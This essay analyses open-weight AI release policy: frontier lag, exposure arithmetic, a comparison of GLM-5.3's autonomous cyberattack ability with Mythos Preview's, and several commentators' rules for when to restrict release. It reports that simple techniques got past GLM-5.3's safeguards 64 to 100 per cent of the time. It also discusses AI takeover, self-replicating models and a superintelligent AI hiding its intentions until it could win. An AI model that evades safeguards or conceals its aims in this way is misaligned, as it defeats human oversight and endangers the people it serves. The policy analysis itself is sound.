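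One commenter predicted in 2023 that the gap would close, because each improvement needed more computing power than the last and the leaders would have to use ever more to keep the same lead. The commenter also put the chance at more than 30 per cent that, within five years, AI would speed up AI research so much that the leaders pulled away instead. The gap has since shrunk a lot without closing, but that doesn't show the commenter was right about the cause. Amodei gives another cause, distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. He thinks it can bring Chinese models within a few months of American ones but not level with them.

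The cause also matters for the worry that closed developers might stop over safety concerns while open models kept improving. If open developers rely heavily on distillation, a pause by closed developers would slow them too, though they could still catch up with existing models. If they don't, they might overtake the closed ones, and Marks's procedure would become the ban he described. A lead also may not help people without access to the leading model. Mythos Preview put Anthropic's chosen partners months ahead of attackers, but it did much less for organisations outside the programme.

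### An illustration of the time at risk

A simple calculation shows how the lag and the speed of the defence work together. Suppose defenders start work when a dangerous ability first appears in a closed model. Let H be the number of months they need to harden the systems at risk, L the frontier lag, and D the time a developer waits between having an equally capable open model ready and publishing its weights. The period in which anyone can use the ability and the defences are not ready is then:

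exposure = the larger of 0 and H − L − D

The hardening times and the six-month wait in this table are invented for illustration. The 20-month lag is Marks's figure, and six months falls within the 2026 estimates for cyber.

| Hardening time (H) | Frontier lag (L) | Exposure with no wait (D = 0) | Exposure with a six-month wait (D = 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 months | 20 months | 28 months | 22 months |
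| 48 months | 6 months | 42 months | 36 months |
| 3 months | 20 months | 0 | 0 |
| 3 months | 6 months | 0 | 0 |

The shorter lag adds 14 months of exposure when the defence is slow, and none when it is quick. It has therefore made open release much riskier in fields like vaccines than in fields like browser updates. But at a lag of three months, roughly Raschka's current figure, even a quick defence that takes three months is ready only on the day of release, so any delay leaves people exposed.

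A fixed waiting period like the one Ngo proposed shortens the exposure but may not end it. Under Marks's rule, the developer extends the waiting period, D, until the exposure is zero. If a defence takes four years and the lag is six months, the developer waits 42 months. This works only if every developer complies. If one company publishes an equally capable model immediately, people are exposed for the full 42 months, however long its competitors wait.

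The calculation also assumes that defenders learn of the ability as soon as a closed model has it. If the developer keeps it secret, or nobody tests for it, defenders have only part of the lag to prepare.

### GLM-5.3 and whether evidence comes in time

Marks expected people to see a closed model do something dangerous before an open one could. That happened with cyberattacks. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview could build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish without human help. Anthropic limited access because it expected others to gain the same ability. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and published the weights on 25 August, according to noze.

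Five Anthropic researchers then compared the two models in a report of 29 September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). They concluded that GLM-5.3 was also strong at building complete attacks on its own. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) sets out the scores. On ExploitBench, the models had to build complete attacks from known bugs in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be chance. On a second test, which required taking full control of open-source programs, GLM-5.3 scored 4 per cent and Mythos Preview 6 per cent. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero.

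One researcher also set GLM-5.3 to work on a popular browser for a day, giving it less than an hour of attention. The model found several previously unknown bugs and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

The researchers objected most to GLM-5.3's safeguards. Simple techniques got past them between 64 and 100 per cent of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increased what malicious people could do, but added that defenders could use it too.

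Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion, because it sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's free ones and the comparison of safeguards favours its own products. In July, Amodei had acknowledged accusations that the company wanted a ban to protect its business, and denied that it had ever advocated one. The claim that GLM-5.3 nearly matches Mythos Preview rests mainly on Anthropic's tests, but other sources support the claim that it is a capable attacker. On 17 September, CAISI had called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model, and Epoch AI's work on Firefox followed in October. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai itself reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, against 78.0 per cent for Anthropic's later Mythos 5. That score is not comparable with 50 successes in 410 attempts, because ExploitBench can also measure how far a model gets towards a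 complete attack.

The AI writer Nathan Lambert gave the main rebuttal on 6 October. According to *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026), he pointed out that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model more than a month after its release, and thought this weakened the case for banning open models. The absence of such reports counts against the most alarming predictions, since a tool that made serious attacks easy for anyone would probably have left some public trace by then. But six weeks is a short time, attackers have no reason to name the model they used, and investigators may never find out. Lambert's point is about damage done so far, and it does not affect Anthropic's measurements of capability.

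The general warning arrived in time, about four months before the weights came out. Z.ai also recognised the danger in its own model. It gave selected security partners early access and held back the weights for safety testing, but it limited the delay to two weeks and released them three days before that limit. CAISI published its assessment 23 days after the release, and Anthropic published its report 12 days later. The evidence required by Marks's rule, "if there is evidence of danger, then restrict", existed by April, but nobody with authority over Z.ai had adopted the rule.

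## Where different people put the line

No government held Z.ai to a release rule in 2026, and people who had followed the evidence closely still disagreed about which rule to adopt. They differ over what should block a release, which benefits to weigh against the harm, and who has to act. Marks gives benefits no weight once evaluators find a serious novel harm, whereas most other people count the benefits but disagree about how large they are.

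### Whether releases had helped research

Marks believed that LLaMA-2 had been good for the world, including for alignment research. One commenter on *Thoughts on open source AI* doubted this. The commenter expected misuse to matter later, but thought that for the time being shared weights mainly sped up both safety and capabilities research. The commenter guessed that this did more harm than good, though reasonable people could disagree.

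Another commenter tried to check by skimming, with one other person, the summaries of about 20 papers that cited Llama 2. They judged that about 7 did more for safety, about 5 did more for capabilities and about 8 favored neither. The commenter took this as a small reason to think the effects had been positive so far.

It is a very small reason. If each of the 12 papers that leaned one way had been equally likely to lean the other, a split at least as uneven as 7 to 5 would occur 77 per cent of the time. The count also gives a minor paper the same weight as an important one. A paper may cite Llama 2 without using it, or the work might have gone just as well with another model. And companies that used the weights to build better products didn't need to publish anything. We can't even tell from the tally whether the effect is positive or negative, which turns out to matter a great deal.

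### Greenblatt's trade-off

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, put numbers on the trade-off in June 2025. Anthropic had recently released Claude Opus 4 and could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons, including biological ones. Greenblatt thought that other companies had similar models or soon would, and asked what would happen if they published their models' weights.

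He expected about 100,000 deaths a year, compared with a world in which nobody published such models and closed models had good safeguards. Most of the deaths come from a small added chance of a pandemic like Covid-19, which by his figure killed about 30 million people. He put the added chance at somewhat more than 0.1 per cent a year. Those two numbers give a lower total than his:

0.1% × 30 million = 30,000 deaths a year

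To reach 100,000, the added chance would have to be about 0.33 per cent, or the average pandemic would have to kill 100 million people. "Somewhat more than 0.1 per cent" is unlikely to mean 0.33, so the worst cases presumably make up the difference. Greenblatt points out that a few pandemics cause most of the deaths and that one AI-assisted attack might inspire others, but he gives no figure for either effect. One reader thought even 0.1 per cent was too low. His estimate is useful only as an order of magnitude.

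Greenblatt values each life at $1 million to $10 million, allowing for the wider economic damage of a pandemic, which makes the yearly cost $100 billion to $1 trillion. To offset that cost, publishing the weights would have to raise economic output by 0.1 to 1 per cent more than the same models would if they stayed closed. (The percentages fit a world economy of about $100 trillion.) He doubts the ordinary benefits are that large. If they were the only benefits, he would consider the releases harmful.

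Greenblatt nevertheless thinks the releases are probably worth it, because he expects them to make a much larger danger, AI takeover, less likely. He puts the chance that AI systems take control from humans at roughly 30 per cent, and expects takeover and other AI causes to kill perhaps 20 per cent of people. He expects open weights to reduce the risk of takeover by letting researchers outside the companies train a model however they like, study a version that refuses nothing, and look at its internal workings, and by showing the public what AI can do.

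He does not work out how much the releases would have to reduce the risk from AI, but his figures allow a rough answer. Twenty per cent of 8 billion people is 1.6 billion expected deaths, and 100,000 is about 0.006 per cent of that. Each year's releases would break even if they cut the expected deaths from AI by that percentage. For someone who expected AI to kill only 0.1 per cent of people, the cut would have to be more than 1 per cent.

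With stakes this high, a tiny benefit to safety outweighs a great many deaths from bioweapons, but a tiny harm to safety would matter just as much. Greenblatt accepts that open models also help outsiders make AI more capable, which he considers probably bad on balance. If the commenter was right that the boost to research is harmful, the releases would lead to deaths from less safe AI as well as from bioweapons. Greenblatt's case therefore depends on the same unsettled question as the tally of 20 papers, and he says he has not fully justified his answer.

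He also names two conditions that would change his mind. If he expected governments and companies to handle the later risks competently, the deaths would probably not be worth it. If companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models, most of the benefit would disappear. The second condition suggests a less harmful policy than publishing weights, since a company can give a few hundred researchers deep access without giving it to everyone.

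### Where Greenblatt would stop

Greenblatt thinks open release will probably become harmful once models can greatly speed up AI research, perhaps with algorithms improving 1.5 times as fast as before. He thinks the same about models that can copy themselves to new computers and keep themselves running without human help. He is less sure about models that significantly speed up research into novel bioweapons. Like Marks, he would change the threshold as circumstances change. Better screening of DNA orders would reduce deaths from bioweapons, and if people had basically solved misalignment, he might welcome very capable open models.

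In the meantime, he would neither campaign for releasing models that help amateurs make bioweapons nor advise people worried about takeover to campaign against releasing them. Campaigning against release would start a damaging fight with supporters of open weights over releases that he thinks probably help. He still wants companies to test their models properly, remove virology from the training data, lobby for screening of DNA orders and keep the safety promises they have made. He would consider it aggressive for a company to release a model that helps amateurs make bioweapons unless an impartial and legitimate body, such as a citizens' assembly, had made the decision.

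Marks's rule would hold back a model that significantly helps amateurs make bioweapons until screening and other defences were in place. Greenblatt would tolerate its release before then and accept the resulting deaths. This is the main practical difference between them, and it arises because Greenblatt counts a benefit that Marks's rule leaves out.

One reader objected that safety researchers had barely used the largest open models of the time, DeepSeek's R1 and V3, and mostly worked with models of 8 billion or 32 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). The reader argued that developers could therefore publish good small models and keep the largest ones closed. Small models would become dangerous later than large ones, and removing biology from their training data would be less of a loss, because customers who wanted biology would be using a large model anyway. Greenblatt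 replied that researchers did use a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and would probably move to somewhat bigger ones, and that models of that size could come close to the frontier. He also saw a substantial chance that further open models would hardly matter.

The objection seems right about 2025, and it weakens his case for the models that would cause the deaths. A release could still alert the public to what AI can do even if no safety researcher downloaded it.

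When OpenAI released gpt-oss that August, Greenblatt applied his reasoning to it in *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results*, estimating that the release would cause about 2,000 additional deaths. This is far below the earlier figure of 100,000, partly because other developers had already published similar models and partly because it covers one release rather than a year of all such models. He thought there was a 25 per cent chance that gpt-oss would in hindsight meet the "High" standard for biology, though OpenAI had concluded from its own tests that it did not. He considered the release good on balance but was reluctant to endorse it because of the deaths he expected it to cause.

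Some readers questioned whether anyone could estimate the deaths. One thought the model was so heavily tuned to public tests, and so weak outside them, that it posed almost no risk. Greenblatt granted that this was plausible. Another, who had worked in a laboratory, pointed out that the tests miss manual skills, such as handling a pipette without contaminating a sample, and concluded that nobody really knew the risk.

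### The industry letter

In July 2026, after the Trump administration had considered action against Chinese open models, a group of companies published a letter in favour of open weights. The copy in NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* has 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face. More companies kept joining, so news reports disagreed about who had signed. By 3 August, the list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) had more than 270 signatories, including Google and OpenAI, which sell mostly closed models, but not Anthropic.

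The signatories cite benefits that Greenblatt considered too small to matter much. Universities and small companies can build on an advanced model without paying to train one. Customers can keep their data private and avoid depending on one supplier, and competition lowers prices. The signatories also argue that open models improve safety, because more people can look for flaws in them and defenders need tools as good as the attackers'. They warn that a few closed models would be single points of failure.

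The letter's signers concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that nobody can recall weights once they are released. But they oppose "premature restrictions" and want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". They don't say what would count as demonstrating a harm. If test results count, their position is close to Marks's idea of restricting release when there is evidence of danger. Tests had already shown by April that a closed model could build complete cyberattacks. If only actual damage counts, the evidence might not arrive until after the weights that caused the damage were released. The letter is useful as a list of benefits, but a regulator could not use it to decide a particular case.

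### What Amodei wants instead

Dario Amodei answered the letter on 27 July, in a statement published by Anthropic. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and agreed with the signatories about access, competition and customers' control. But he thought open release was at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders, and he wanted tests to determine which.

He rejected a ban on American businesses using Chinese open models, because the people likely to misuse a model are not legitimate American businesses. He mainly feared that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI and use it for conquest or repression. It could do that with a model it never published, so he wanted tighter controls on chips and action against large-scale distillation.

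To address misuse, Amodei proposed mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, exempting less capable models from startups and universities. He had described such a system in June, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* he compared it to how the Federal Aviation Administration approves aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that makes the other three worse. The government could then block a model that posed unacceptable risks.

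A developer that keeps the weights can add safeguards after a bad test result, but users can strip safeguards from a published model. A regulator would therefore often have to block a model's open release while allowing a closed one. Amodei's policy would ban some open models, though not open models as a category, and could cover most of the best ones as capabilities grow. He also thinks testing has to be global to work, and hopes China would cooperate at least on biological weapons.

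The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress that autumn set a much higher bar for blocking a model. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) said the bill arguably made a dangerous release harder to stop than it is under existing law, and suggested that the company's business interests were behind it. Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that Anthropic then said it would revise the bill.

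The word "imminent" is poorly suited to open weights. Greenblatt's figure of 100,000 deaths a year is an expected toll, based on a chance of well under 1 per cent that something terrible happens in any one year. That toll is 2,000 times the bill's figure of 50 people, yet a court might well find that no particular disaster was imminent. By the time a disaster was imminent, the weights would have been public for months or years.

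### Waiting for a small disaster

In the August Astral Codex Ten post *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the blogger Scott Alexander called Amodei's statement ambiguous. Amodei had supported open models without dangerous capabilities, but the industry expected open models to be dangerously good at hacking within a year, and Alexander found no answer to what should happen then.

Alexander is neutral. He doubts that open weights can last, but would let the public discover this for itself. In his view, people won't sacrifice anything to prevent a disaster, then overreact after a small one. He therefore thinks safety advocates should campaign in advance only where waiting for the first small disaster would be too late. He thinks a takeover by a superintelligent AI is one such case, because the AI would hide its intentions until it could win. He doesn't put hacking in this category, because a wave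 of AI-assisted attacks might cost billions of dollars but would also make governments act.

He extends the argument to bioterrorism with more hesitation. Most bioterrorists are incompetent, and the median number of deaths in the attacks by non-state groups that Wikipedia lists is zero. He argues that AI will make such attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times deadlier, and that a poisoning campaign that killed two people with AI's help would be enough to prompt a ban. He acknowledges the best objection, which is that attempts are so rare, and AI improves so fast, that there may be no attack between the first stage and the second. He answers that AI would also make attacks more frequent, and that hacking would frighten people in any case.

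The median is the wrong measure of this risk. If there were a 0.33 per cent chance each year of a pandemic that killed 30 million people, the median year would have no deaths, but the average would be about 100,000. Both men could be right about the past, and the first successful attack could still be the catastrophe. Alexander's plan also requires investigators to notice that AI helped and a government to be able to act on that finding. A ban after the first attack would not remove the models already on people's computers. That may be tolerable for hacking, where people can fix programs one at a time.

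Alexander hopes to preserve people's ownership of their AI. People who hold the weights can use their AI without a company's permission, and he thinks this could matter a great deal if AI becomes central to life. He also expects a fight over open weights to use up the safety movement's political capital without achieving anything. He and Greenblatt estimate the danger very differently but give safety advocates nearly the same advice: leave this fight alone for now.

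### Stopping the frontier

On 24 November, danielms (2026) argued in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* that the debate was about the wrong models. For danielms, the urgent danger is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors until nobody can contain them. Current open models are not intelligent enough to do this and cannot work for long enough, and smaller developers lack the computing power to use them that way. The models inside the leading companies are far ahead at AI research, and danielms thinks the gap is probably widening. The proposed remedy, which requires no ban on open weights, is for outside regulators to halt frontier development, as a bill before Congress would.

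Amodei shares some of this worry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation. He wanted companies to slow down and to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called for legal speed limits to prevent full self-improvement, but still considered a halt neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

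If closed models are already speeding up AI research this much, open models may eventually cross Greenblatt's line too, even if they are further behind at research than at other tasks. A halt would then make open weights a more pressing question, because open developers in countries that had not joined could overtake the frontier models whose development had stopped. danielms is persuasive about which models are more dangerous today, but a halt would still need a rule for open models released after it began.

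### Who gains from each answer

Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, complained in July that self-interest on all sides had taken over the debate and kept it shallow. NVIDIA sells the chips that run open models, Microsoft and Amazon rent out servers for them, and many of the other signatories build products on models they would rather not pay for. Anthropic sells closed models, and Amodei admits that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, though he denies that this is his aim. White House adviser David Sacks was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. danielms discloses working for a company that serves open models, and Greenblatt expected gpt-oss to help Redwood's own research.

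These interests are a reason to check the claims, and some claims are better supported than others. Amodei's argument that a ban on business use would not stop criminals goes against his company's commercial interest and is easy to verify by reasoning. The signatories' claim that openness favours defenders strongly serves their own interests, and they support it mainly with an analogy to open-source software.

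| Who | What would bar a release | Benefits that count | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks | A significant novel harm that society has not yet hardened itself against | None, once evaluators have found such a harm | Evaluators, the developer and the people who run the affected systems; he names no certifier |
| Greenblatt | Ability to speed up AI research about 1.5-fold or to replicate autonomously; less surely, help with novel bioweapons | Outside safety research and public awareness, if they make takeover less likely | Developers, by testing models and filtering their training data; ideally an impartial body decides on release |
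| Signatories of the industry letter | "Real and demonstrated harms", which they do not define | Access, competition, customers' control and defence | Government, by funding computing power and avoiding early restrictions |
| Amodei | Unacceptable risk in mandatory tests for four dangers | Value to businesses, developers and researchers | Outside testers and a government that can block release, eventually including China's |
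| Alexander | A first limited disaster | Users' ownership of their AI; the safety movement's political capital | Government, after the disaster |
| danielms | Nothing at present; halt frontier development instead | Not part of the argument | Outside regulators, through a law that binds frontier developers |
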